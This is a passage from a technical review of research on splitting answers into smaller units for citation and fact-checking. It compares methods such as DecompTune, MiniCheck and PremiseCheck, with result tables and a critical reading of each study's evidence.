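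This is a better test of splitting than most because both conditions use the same model, answers and documents, but the prompts differ in more than whether they ask for splitting. The direct prompt is a few lines long and asks for citations that are each necessary and together sufficient. The splitting prompt has eleven rules about good and bad units, and the *Great Gatsby* example, which shows the model that a linking fact needs its own citation. Without that example, a model may cite only the sentence that states the final answer. Adding the same hint to the direct prompt would show how much of the gain comes from splitting.

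The scoring may also favour splitting on MuSiQue. A language model chose the citations that count as correct for that dataset, apparently for the test questions as well as the training ones. Its instructions required at least one sentence from every paragraph in the context. A system that cites one sentence for each reasoning step will tend to match those citations.

### How DecompTune trains a small model

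Small models couldn't follow the splitting prompt reliably. Balasubramanian and colleagues got better results by having the models split the answer in one call and find a citation for each unit in a separate call, but this is slow. DecompTune trains a small model to do both steps in one call. The researchers used the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

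The training set has about 90,000 examples, with units written by a stronger language model. To lengthen some passages, a model also added filler text around the original sentences and was instructed not to repeat the information in them. The filler made the supporting sentences harder to find without creating new correct citations.

In the first stage, supervised training, the model learns to imitate written-out reasoning that leads from the answer to units and citations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes eight outputs for each example, a program scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

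The score combines three equally weighted rewards, including one for following the output format and one for copying citations word for word from the source. The share of citations that matched the source stayed close to 100% during training with the copying reward, but fell quickly without it.

The third reward compares the citations with the correct ones, using a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The standard formula for such a score is:

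weighted F1 = 1 / (α / recall + (1 − α) / precision)

Setting α to 0.5 gives ordinary F1. DecompTune uses 0.75, so its reward penalizes a missing citation more than an unnecessary one. In the earlier bridge example, the system that cites sentences 1, 3 and 4 would score 0.89 instead of 0.80, and the one that cites only sentence 1 would score 0.57 instead of 0.67.

The table shows F1 on the test questions. The untrained model used the slower method with separate calls.

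| Model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | QASPER | Verifiability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.302 | 0.257 | 0.407 |
| 7B, supervised training only | 0.414 | 0.566 | 0.326 | 0.308 | 0.404 |
| 7B, both stages | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.462 | 0.492 | 0.642 |
| 14B, both stages | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.455 | 0.520 | 0.650 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.802 | 0.751 | 0.478 | 0.402 | 0.608 |
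| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.514 | 0.560 | 0.449 | 0.483 | 0.501 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.592 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.414 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o | 0.380 | 0.523 | 0.430 | 0.328 | 0.415 |

After supervised training, the model matched the untrained model's overall score with a single call. Reinforcement learning then added 0.238 to that score, mostly by making the model cite more of the right sentences. Recall rose from 0.301 to 0.621, while precision rose only from 0.637 to 0.669. A 7B model trained with ordinary F1 reached an overall score of 0.618, so the extra weight on recall accounts for about a tenth of the gain.

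The 7B model scored higher overall than the four larger models, which received the splitting prompt but no training. However, DecompTune's training examples came from the same four datasets, so it could learn how many sentences their labels usually include. Claude Sonnet 4 had higher precision than DecompTune (0.734) but much lower recall (0.398), so it may have cited too few sentences to match these labels.

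A second evaluation included summaries from two datasets that weren't in the training data. GPT-4.1 judged whether each citation supported part of the summary, and whether the citations together supported all of it. On these datasets, DecompTune scored 0.08 to 0.11 higher than the untrained 7B model on both measures, so some of what it learned carried over to new data. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than DecompTune on both measures. On summaries of government reports, for example, Claude scored 0.887 for individual citations and DecompTune scored 0.699.

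The comparison also leaves out the retrievers that did well in earlier experiments. On Verifiability, MonoT5 scored about 0.6 using whole answer sentences with one citation each, above DecompTune's 0.492. On QASPER, MonoT5 scored 0.29, well below DecompTune. These comparisons are rough because the studies may have prepared the data differently, but they suggest that DecompTune is most useful when the evidence is scattered.

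### Does DecompTune's gain come from splitting?

The supervised model already split its answers but did no better overall than the untrained one. Reinforcement learning then raised its score without changing the basic procedure. None of the three rewards measures the quality of the units, so the model could have learned to choose better citations without learning to split its answers better.

To isolate the effect of splitting, the researchers would need to train a second model to cite without splitting, using the same examples and the same rewards for correct and word-for-word citations. The paper's October 2025 preprint includes no such model, so its training results show that a small model can learn to cite well while splitting, but not that it needs to split.

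The closest substitute is *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to write answers and cite source sentences after each answer sentence, without splitting those sentences into smaller units. The model also had to label each citation as a quotation, a compression (a summary or paraphrase) or an inference. A citation counted as correct only if its label was also correct.

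On this measure, the small model's F1 rose from 32.5 before training to 50.5 after supervised training and 51.2 after reinforcement learning. Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 and GPT-5 scored 17.9. Training can therefore raise F1 substantially, and put a small model ahead of much larger ones, without any splitting.

Reinforcement learning seems to have added little here because its reward also covered the wording of the answer. When the researchers rewarded only citations, F1 reached 60.3, but the answers got worse. DecompTune avoids this trade-off because the answer is already complete. Wei and colleagues used a different dataset and base model, so subtracting their gain from DecompTune's wouldn't measure the effect of splitting.

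### Is one source sentence enough for a unit?

DecompTune's rule of one source sentence per unit can fail if the source sentence depends on its neighbours. For example, if the source sentence uses a pronoun for someone named in the previous sentence, a reader needs both sentences to check the unit, but the model can cite only one.

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when models cite sources while writing an answer. They divided long documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite the chunks. In one example, the model cited a sentence that named the medieval figure Alberic III but missed the nearby sentences that explained the relevant family relationship. A paragraph-sized chunk contained both the name and the explanation.

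Larger chunks include more evidence, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. For statements citing four to seven sentences in total, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 0.507 with single-sentence chunks and 0.687 with four-sentence chunks. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best chunk size was larger than the smallest available. Chunk size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

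The scoring probably exaggerates this advantage. Precision is the share of cited chunks that contain something relevant. If only one of four sentences is relevant, citing them separately gives a precision of 0.25, but citing them as one chunk gives a precision of 1. The main analysis also leaves out statements that cite only one sentence, as DecompTune units usually do. The study is therefore a reason to test a looser rule, such as letting a unit cite neighbouring sentences, but it doesn't show that this would improve DecompTune.

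### Planning an answer from its sources

A model can also choose its evidence before it writes the answer. In *GENERATION PROGRAMS* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a small program for each answer sentence. When run, the program copies, paraphrases, shortens or combines selected numbered source sentences to produce the answer sentence. The source sentences it used become the citations.

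For the bridge, a program could combine source sentences 1 and 3 into "The Varrick Bridge opened in 1931 and is 420 metres long", with both citations attached. The program records where the sentence's parts came from, so nobody has to split it afterwards.

The researchers compared this with ALCE, in which the model writes the answer and citations together. Both methods used GPT-4o. An automatic verifier measured citation quality, and the answer score measured overlap with a reference answer.

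| Task | Citation F1, ALCE | Citation F1, GenerationPrograms | Answer score, ALCE | Answer score, GenerationPrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (ASQA) | 54.2 | 79.4 | 42.3 | 41.0 |
| Long-form questions (LFQA) | 54.0 | 82.8 | 39.9 | 32.3 |
| News summaries | 55.2 | 90.0 | 20.0 | 19.3 |

GenerationPrograms greatly improved the citations but made the answers somewhat worse. Part of the improvement comes from the format, since it always provides a citation, while ALCE left 16% to 36% of sentences without one. Even with a source recorded, about 14% of the individual steps on ASQA produced text that didn't follow from the sentences they used.

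GenerationPrograms can also find citations for a finished answer by writing a program that would reproduce it. On LFQA, where people had marked the correct source sentences, this gave an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for an ordinary prompt. One of the reported figures may be wrong, because a precision of 53.4 and a recall of 37.3 are too low to produce an average F1 above about 45. Even then, the gap would be very large, but the baseline looks weak, since GPT-4 scored 0.39 (39 on this scale) on Verifiability when Ramu and colleagues prompted it with whole sentences. Verifiability and LFQA draw on the same collection of search-engine answers.

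The programs only rearrange and reword text. Wan and colleagues say the system isn't meant for questions that need multi-hop reasoning, so it isn't a substitute for DecompTune on MuSiQue.

Other systems cite sources during reasoning or write answers that are already divided into units. The model in *REFACT* (2026) restates facts from the source between special markers inside its reasoning. *CAGE* (2026) has the model write one short sentence for each group of supporting documents. Each sentence makes a single factual claim and has its own citations. This format makes later splitting largely unnecessary, but it can make the answer read like a list.

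Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) argue in *RSAT* that models must cite while they reason, because adding citations later fails. They trained six small models to cite table cells at each reasoning step. An automatic verifier scored whether the cited cells supported the steps, and the scores averaged 0.224 after supervised training and 0.826 after reinforcement learning. When untrained models were asked to add citations afterwards, only 12.7% of their outputs had the required format.

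That comparison doesn't establish the claim, because only the models that cited during reasoning were trained. Most of the other models' failures were empty or malformed outputs rather than wrong citations. DecompTune is also a counterexample, since it uses a model of similar size to add citations to finished answers.

Training seems to need a reward for the citations themselves. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy removed the reward for supporting evidence, the verifier's score fell from 0.97 to 0.03. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found no overall improvement in attribution when reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. To discourage citations based only on matching words, it proposes copying a phrase from the model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and penalizing the model if it then cites that passage instead.

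### Splitting or looking for evidence?

A model can also reach a support verdict in a single pass. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) had models split a claim, look in the source for evidence for or against each unit, and then combine the results. They added these steps one at a time to see which mattered. The table averages their results for eight models over three datasets, with 100 examples from each.

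| Instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge the claim directly | 74.1% |
| Split it and judge each unit | 73.3% |
| Also separate contradicted units from those the source doesn't settle | 75.0% |
| Also find evidence for each unit | 76.4% |

Splitting alone lowered accuracy slightly, but the full procedure raised it by 2.3 points over direct checking. In a small sample that Eliav and colleagues checked by hand, the full instructions also raised the share of units with correct evidence from about 70% to at least 97%. But they didn't test a model that looks for evidence without splitting the claim first, so the gain might come from the search for evidence alone.

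## Does splitting make support verdicts more accurate?

Eliav and colleagues found that splitting alone slightly lowered the accuracy of support verdicts. Other researchers have reported gains of several points, losses of similar size, or no change. The studies differ in their verifiers, the length of their texts, and the rule for combining unit verdicts, and each of these differences can reverse the result.

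### Early studies disagreed

In 2023, Kamoi and colleagues reported a gain from splitting. They checked sentences both whole and as Claim-Split units, using two sizes of T5, a 2019 Google language model, with extra training on the entailment dataset ANLI. They scored each split sentence by taking the harmonic mean of its unit scores. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a random supported sentence scores higher than a random unsupported one, which is 50% for guessing.

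| Test set | T5-Large, whole | T5-Large, units | T5-3B, whole | T5-3B, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | 79.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Fact-checking claims (VitaminC, longest 500) | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS, longest 500) | 83.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| News summaries (FRANK) | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

Splitting raised seven of the eight scores, and the smaller model gained more on every test set. When the researchers trained T5-3B on WiCE as well as ANLI, it reached 88.2 on whole WiCE sentences, and splitting added only 1.5 points.

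WiCE's design favours splitting in two ways. Annotators judged only the units, and a program worked out each sentence's label from their judgements. T5 also read the cited web pages in chunks of up to 256 tokens and kept the highest score, so a whole sentence needed all its evidence in one chunk, while each of its units could use a different one.

WiCE also tested GPT-4 (2023) on 100 sentences and 100 units, giving it the correct evidence for each. GPT-4 judged about 77% of the sentences and 92% of the units correctly. This gap doesn't by itself show that splitting makes sentence verdicts more accurate, because a WiCE sentence has three units on average. If GPT-4's errors are independent, it gets all three units right only 78% of the time (0.92³), about the same as its accuracy on whole sentences. Sentence verdicts based on the units could be somewhat more accurate than that, because a wrong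 verdict on one unit doesn't always change the verdict on the sentence.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *FELM* that the effect of splitting depended on the verifier. They collected ChatGPT's answers in five areas and had experts mark which segments, usually sentences, contained errors. Verifiers then judged each segment either whole or split into units with a FActScore-style prompt. A split segment passed only if all its units did. The table shows the verifiers' F1 for finding segments with errors, both when they relied on their own knowledge and when they also received text from the experts' reference pages.

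| Verifier | No source, whole | No source, units | With source, whole | With source, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B (2023) | 28.9 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 4.9 | 11.8 | 15.7 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 35.4 | 33.1 | 48.3 | 46.0 |

When ChatGPT checked whole segments, it accepted almost all of them. Given source text, it found 10% of the errors this way and 20% after splitting, with nearly the same precision. Splitting gave it several chances per segment to notice a problem. Vicuna's gain means little because its balanced accuracy stayed close to that of random guessing.

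GPT-4 lost 2.3 points both with and without sources, although the paper's text gives the loss without sources as 4.5. Most of the loss with sources came from writing and recommendation tasks, where F1 fell from 52.2 to 31.3. F1 fell by only about three points on world knowledge and on science.

In 2024, *MiniCheck* found that splitting had almost no effect on GPT-4's accuracy and mixed effects on that of small verifiers. It split sentences from nine datasets using Claim-Split's prompt, with two to four units per sentence, and counted a sentence as supported only if every unit was supported. A tenth dataset already consisted of single facts. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over all ten.

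| Verifier | Whole sentences | Units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 75.3 | 75.6 | +0.3 |
| SummaC-CV (2021) | 62.1 | 58.8 | −3.3 |
| SummaC-ZS (2021) | 67.9 | 69.1 | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval (2022) | 66.5 | 64.6 | −1.9 |
| AlignScore (2023) | 70.4 | 71.5 | +1.1 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA (2024) | 72.7 | 73.2 | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA (2024) | 72.6 | 72.7 | +0.1 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | 74.7 | 73.3 | −1.4 |

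Splitting changed GPT-4's scores on individual datasets more than it changed the average. It raised the score from 67.6 to 73.2 on sentences from search engines' answers but lowered it from 80.4 to 77.6 on WiCE. Five of the eight verifiers did worse on WiCE with units, although Kamoi and colleagues had found gains on the same dataset. The strict rule probably contributed, since Kamoi and colleagues had used the more forgiving harmonic mean.

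### Splitting can act like a change of threshold

The measured benefit of splitting can also depend on the metric. AUROC depends only on how a verifier ranks sentences, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold for accepting them. Requiring every unit to pass usually makes a verifier stricter, which can raise balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold even if the verifier is no better at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones.

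Splitting may have helped AlignScore partly by making up for a poorly chosen threshold. Nearly all the gain came from one set of news summaries, where splitting raised balanced accuracy from 52.4 to 65.6. Checking whole sentences instead, with a threshold chosen on separate labelled examples, raised it to 62.6. Averaged over the ten datasets, AlignScore reached 72.2 with adjusted thresholds and 71.5 with splitting, while SummaC-ZS reached 70.4 and 69.1. Adjusting the threshold worked better on average for both verifiers, but it requires labelled examples of the right kind of text.

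### Teaching a verifier to check a whole sentence

MiniCheck-FT5, the strongest small verifier in the table, lost accuracy when it received units. This may be because the researchers designed its training data to teach a model to check several facts in an unsplit sentence.

One method starts from a sentence and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the sentence into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination.
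3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the original sentence.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each without one of the sentences. One fact then usually lacks support, so the whole sentence does too.

For the bridge sentence, one document might cover the opening, the length and the designer, while another omits a detail needed to identify the designer. The sentence would be labelled supported for the first document and unsupported for the second. The researchers also merge some of the facts into shorter sentences, such as "The Varrick Bridge opened in 1931 and is 420 metres long", which would be labelled supported for both. To get all these labels right, a model has to identify each fact in a sentence and check it against the document.

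The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence, and a program deletes the document's sentences one at a time. GPT-4 then checks whether the remaining text still supports each fact in the summary. If any fact has lost its support, the summary sentence becomes an unsupported example.

The two methods produced 14,000 training examples. Without these examples, MiniCheck-FT5's average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9, so they matter far more than splitting at the time of checking. Human reviewers agreed with only about 80% of the labels in a small sample. This approach still uses splitting, but only once, when the researchers prepare the training data.

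### Four kinds of text and three verifiers

To find out why earlier results conflicted, Hu and colleagues tested three splitters and three verifiers on the same texts. The verifiers were AlignScore (2023), GPT-4o mini (2024) and a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model (2024). GPT-4o mini also wrote the units. The system accepted a text if the harmonic mean of its unit scores exceeded 0.5.

Each unit had its own evidence search, in Wikipedia for WiCE and on Google for the other datasets, while each unsplit text had only one. The results therefore reflect the search as well as the verdict. This matters because Akhter and colleagues found that splitting helped only when each unit had its own evidence. The table shows balanced accuracy.

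| Text | Verifier | Whole | VeriScore units | Claim-Split units | FActScore units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.80 | 52.17 | 56.26 | 56.87 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.01 | 74.74 | 76.81 | 71.11 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.38 | 53.93 | 55.17 | 56.52 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.50 | 59.34 | 59.22 | 56.72 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o mini | 58.43 | 59.37 | 58.19 | 58.06 |
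| FELM | AlignScore | 50.87 | 56.11 | 50.98 | 54.52 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.84 | 58.97 | 58.81 | 56.29 |
| FELM | GPT-4o mini | 65.28 | 67.28 | 64.42 | 57.86 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.24 | 51.76 | 54.57 | 53.04 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.23 | 56.94 | 50.48 | 50.69 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o mini | 54.59 | 54.20 | 55.91 | 49.64 |

Splitting raised AlignScore's accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, MiniCheck's in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o mini's in 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and tends to harm strong ones. But AlignScore's accuracy was close to chance before splitting and never exceeded 57. On all four datasets, at least one other verifier was more accurate with whole texts than AlignScore was with any kind of unit, so replacing a weak verifier is more useful than splitting texts for it.

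The pattern also depends partly on which model writes the units. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B writing them and describe the trends as similar, but AlignScore improved in only 6 of 12 comparisons. On WiCE, FActScore units now lowered AlignScore's accuracy to 52.44, and on FELM, GPT-4o mini's gain from VeriScore units became a loss, with accuracy at 62.49. MiniCheck still lost 5 to 9 points on WiCE with all three splitters. The evidence that splitting harms a good verifier on single sentences is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps a poor one.

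Some of the differences are small for the amount of data. On FELM, GPT-4o mini's two-point gain is only about four answers. Under BingChat's labels, an answer counts as unsupported only if it contains a refuted claim, but a verifier may also reject a unit for which it finds no evidence. When an answer has dozens of units, the verifier has many chances to make this apparent mistake.

### Stricter on some texts, more lenient on others

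The paper's recall and balanced accuracy figures make it possible to work out how often each verifier accepted supported texts and rejected unsupported ones.

| Text and verifier | Supported texts accepted, whole | Supported texts accepted, FActScore units | Unsupported texts rejected, whole | Unsupported texts rejected, FActScore units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 73% | 53% | 87% | 89% |
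| FELM, MiniCheck | 38% | 81% | 75% | 32% |
| FELM, GPT-4o mini | 79% | 47% | 52% | 68% |

On WiCE, splitting made MiniCheck reject many more supported sentences but hardly any more unsupported ones. On FELM, splitting made MiniCheck much more lenient and GPT-4o mini much stricter, although both models checked the same answers, split by the same method.

The harmonic mean may explain the difference. If all but one of a text's n units get a perfect score, the harmonic mean falls below 0.5 only when the remaining unit scores less than 1/(n + 1). With three units, a score under 0.25 is enough to reject the text, but with nine, about the average for FActScore on FELM, the score has to be under 0.10. If GPT-4o mini gives doubtful units scores near zero and MiniCheck gives them moderately low scores, a long list of units will make GPT-4o mini stricter and MiniCheck more lenient. The published results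 don't include the unit scores that could confirm this.

The same table shows why a rise in F1 can mislead. Hu and colleagues highlight a large F1 gain for MiniCheck on FELM, from 48 when it checks whole answers to about 68 when it checks units. But 54% of these answers are supported, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 70. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy changed by no more than about two points.

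### Longer and shorter texts

If splitting helps by simplifying difficult texts, it should help more with longer ones. Hu and colleagues tested this by rerunning MiniCheck on inputs of different lengths.

One test lengthened the WiCE sentences by adding the sentences that came before them in Wikipedia. Accuracy without splitting fell from 80.01 to 55.52, slightly below the 55.63 to 56.53 scored with the three splitters. The direction fits the prediction, but a gain of at most about one point is weak evidence. The test also kept the original labels even though the added sentences might lack support, so a verifier could lose points for correctly rejecting a text.

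GPT-4o split each segment of the FELM answers into two shorter claims. On the full answers, VeriScore and Claim-Split had each raised MiniCheck's accuracy by about two points. On the shorter claims, all three splitters lowered its accuracy, from 62.88 to between 59.81 and 61.87.

A third experiment varied both the length of the text and the number of units. The researchers joined neighbouring annotated sentences from BingChat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences. They then told GPT-4o to split each text into an exact number of units, from two to nine. The table gives the F1 for each text length without splitting, with the best number of units, and with nine units.

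| Sentences in the text | F1, unsplit | Best F1 | Units at the best F1 | F1, nine units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | unsplit | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3 or 4 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 3 or 9 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.62 |

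Splitting lowered F1 for single sentences and raised it by at most 0.03 for texts of two to four sentences. For texts of five or more sentences, the best split raised F1 by 0.09 to 0.12, which is the paper's clearest evidence that splitting helps with long texts.

Results were nearly always best when a text was split into no more units than it had sentences. A five-sentence text did best with three or four units, so each unit covered about a sentence or more. The experiment therefore supports dividing a long answer into sentence-sized statements, but not cutting its sentences into smaller facts. Requiring an exact number of units also forced GPT-4o to over-split short texts. A splitter that can stop when it runs out of facts should harm results on a single sentence less than requiring nine units did.

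### A trade-off between easier units and extra errors

Hu and colleagues explain their results with a formula. It treats a verifier's accuracy, A, as a function of the complexity of the text, k:

accuracy without splitting = A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

accuracy with splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

In these formulas:

- k_o is the complexity of the original text, and k_d is the average complexity of a unit. The researchers use length as a rough measure of complexity.
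- e_r is the chance that the single search for the original text causes an error, for example by returning irrelevant pages.
- E_r is the corresponding error from all the units' searches together.
- E_d is the error from splitting, such as a missing cause or an ambiguous pronoun.

Splitting helps if judging simpler statements improves accuracy more than the additional errors reduce it. Suppose a weak verifier judges 70% of whole texts and 85% of units correctly. Each search causes an error 5% of the time, so three independent searches cause at least one error 14% of the time, and splitting causes errors in another 5% of texts. Accuracy is then 0.70 × 0.95 = 67% without splitting and 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.86 = 69% with it. For a stronger verifier that judges 82% of whole texts and 88% of units correctly, splitting lowers accuracy from 78% to 72%, because simpler statements help it less and the additional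 errors are just as frequent.

These numbers are invented, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure E_r or E_d, which they acknowledge. Without those measurements, the formula can't predict whether splitting will help or hurt a new system. It fits either result, since one can conclude afterward that the gain in accuracy was larger than the added errors if splitting helped, or smaller if it hurt.

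The formula also has no separate term for how the verifier's mistakes accumulate across units. A(k_d) is the accuracy on one unit, but the verdict on a text depends on several. If a verifier accepts each true unit independently with a probability of 0.95, and every unit must pass, a fully supported sentence passes 81% of the time with four units (0.95⁴) and 66% with eight (0.95⁸). For 95% of supported sentences to pass, the verifier would have to accept 98.7% of true units with four per sentence, and 99.4% with eight.

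Unsupported sentences show the opposite effect. Suppose each has one false unit, which the verifier catches 80% of the time. When it misses that unit, it may still reject the sentence by mistakenly rejecting a true one.

| Units in the sentence | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 8 | 66% | 86% | 76% |

A verifier with 70% balanced accuracy on whole sentences would be more accurate if they were split into four or eight units. One with 85% would be less accurate, unless it also judged the units more accurately than assumed here. With eight units, some false sentences are rejected only by luck, because the verifier flags a true unit and misses the false one.

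Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the source calls a person by a nickname that the verifier doesn't recognize, the verifier may reject every unit about that person. Supported sentences will then pass more often than this calculation suggests, because the errors are in fewer sentences.

### Results with models from 2026

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison. It checks whether reviewers' comments on research papers are accurate. In one example, a reviewer complains that the researchers tested their method only on Gopher, a model that isn't publicly available. The comment is wrong because the reviewed paper also reports results with a public model.

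The researchers collected 9,267 comments on 217 papers and compared two kinds of verifier. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, reads the paper and reasons about the comment. Jev, released by TypeSafe AI in 2026, is a decision model, which returns only the probability that a statement holds for a document. In the split version, GPT-5.5 rewrites each comment as one to six explicit premises without seeing the paper. Jev then scores each premise, and the comment receives the lowest of these scores. The table shows AUROC, with GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting.

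| Method | Language-processing papers | Machine-learning papers | Natural-science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole comment | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Jev, whole comment | 49.9 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 writes premises, Jev checks them | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 |

Splitting raised Jev's score by 7 to 13 points, to about what GPT-5.5 scored on whole comments. Three other decision models also gained on the language-processing papers, from 57 or less on whole comments to within a point of GPT-5.5. Splitting doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.5 itself, since it was no more accurate than Jev when it checked the premises in Jev's place.

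These results fit the idea that splitting helps weak verifiers, but GPT-5.5 also interprets the comment when it splits it into premises. Reviewers often imply a claim without stating it. For example, the question "Did the authors test other models?" suggests that they didn't, and GPT-5.5 has to turn this into a statement before Jev can check it. Jev may benefit mainly from this interpretation. Having GPT-5.5 rewrite each comment as a single explicit statement, without splitting it, would separate the two effects.

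MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model did worse with premises than with whole comments, as it had with units on WiCE in 2024. According to Song and colleagues, it rejected many correct premises. Because a comment's verdict depends on its lowest premise score, one such mistake is enough to make an accurate comment look wrong. Averaging the premise scores is more lenient, but it lowered the system's AUROC to 59.4.

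Changing what the verifier is asked worked better. When Jev judges whether the paper supports a premise, it gives a low score to a premise the paper doesn't mention, even if nothing contradicts it. The researchers added questions about whether the paper contradicts the premise and averaged the answers. On the language-processing papers, this raised the AUROC from 63.1 to 65.7 when GPT-5.5 wrote the premises without reasoning.

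Splitting also introduced errors. Three annotators examined 164 of the system's failures and, on the language-processing papers, traced 58% of the false alarms to premises that added to the reviewer's point, changed it or made it vaguer. GPT-5.5 made few of the same mistakes when given whole comments. On the other two groups of papers, it failed on only 13% and 15% of the comments that had caused false alarms.

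Combining the methods helps because they make different mistakes. In another test on the language-processing papers, the researchers processed all the comments in a review together. GPT-5.5 scored 67.8 with whole comments and the split version scored 69.0, but the difference wasn't significant. Averaging the two rankings gave 71.5, significantly better than GPT-5.5 with whole comments.

Two other studies from 2026 report benefits for small verifiers, but neither isolates the effect of splitting as clearly. *CREDENCE* found gains on all five of its test sets with a specially trained version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. The gains ranged from 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims already contain only one fact, to 25.8 points on the scientific claims in SciFact. But SciFact's claims were written as atomic statements, each about one aspect of a scientific entity or process, so separating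 joined assertions is unlikely to explain most of the gain on that set.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* uses a version of DeBERTa, a 2021 model, to verify units. Its system beat methods that use similar amounts of computation on three of four test sets. But the system also divides the source into pieces of five different sizes, and subtracts the strongest evidence against each unit from the strongest evidence for it. Either of these steps, rather than splitting the answer, could be responsible for the improvement.

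Even with stronger models as judges, whether splitting improves accuracy varies by dataset. Zhang tested four such models, including Claude Opus 4.6. On one set of questions, all four were 7 to 16 points more accurate when they judged whole answers, but splitting did better on another set.

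## Does each unit need evidence of its own?

Some studies of splitting search for evidence separately for each unit, while others give all the units the same documents. Akhter and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of the disagreement between earlier results. They expect splitting to help only if each unit comes with its own evidence and the verdicts on the units are reliable. To test this, they needed claims for which people had already found the right evidence for every unit.

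### Marking the evidence by hand

The claims come from PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours about five news events. Akhter and colleagues selected the more complex ones and used GPT-3.5 to split them by FActScore's method. They then checked by hand that each unit was worth verifying and made sense on its own. This produced 1,169 units from 399 claims.

The evidence comes from PHEMEPlus, which adds news articles published within two days of each event. Three doctoral students read the articles, highlighted the smallest set of sentences that settled each unit, and labelled the unit true, false or unverified. They used "unverified" when they found no evidence or contradictory evidence. One of the claims is about the Germanwings crash of March 2015.

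| Information unit | What the highlighted evidence reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A Lufthansa Germanwings Airbus jet has crashed. | There were no survivors of the crash. | true |
| The jet was carrying 148 people. | It carried 144 passengers and six crew. | false |
| The crash occurred in southern France. | It crashed in a remote part of southern France. | true |
| The jet was en route from Barcelona to Duesseldorf. | It was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. | true |

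PHEME labels the whole claim true, although one of its units is false. Akhter and colleagues defend this label, arguing that the claim dates from the first reports, when the exact number mattered less than the crash itself. This standard is looser than Rashkin and colleagues' test for attribution, which would reject the claim, and it concerns truth rather than faithfulness to a source.

### Three ways to supply the evidence

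The experiment compares three set-ups. In each of them, Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, decides whether the claim is true or false.

- **Whole claim:** The model receives the claim and all its evidence.
- **Repeated evidence:** The model also receives the units, with a full copy of the evidence after each one.
- **Matched evidence:** Each unit comes with only the sentences that the students highlighted for it.

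In the main experiment, the model also received the students' correct label for every unit. A real system wouldn't have these labels, so Akhter and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound. They then repeated the test without the labels. They excluded unverified claims from both tests, leaving 193 true and 81 false claims in the full dataset.

The last two columns of the table are estimates, worked out from the other scores and the share of true claims.

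| Set-up | Unit labels | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | none | 0.564 | 0.607 | 53% | 68% |
| Repeated evidence | correct | 0.587 | 0.612 | 62% | 60% |
| Matched evidence | correct | 0.627 | 0.656 | 65% | 67% |
| Repeated evidence | none | 0.581 | 0.626 | 55% | 70% |
| Matched evidence | none | 0.549 | 0.622 | 45% | 79% |

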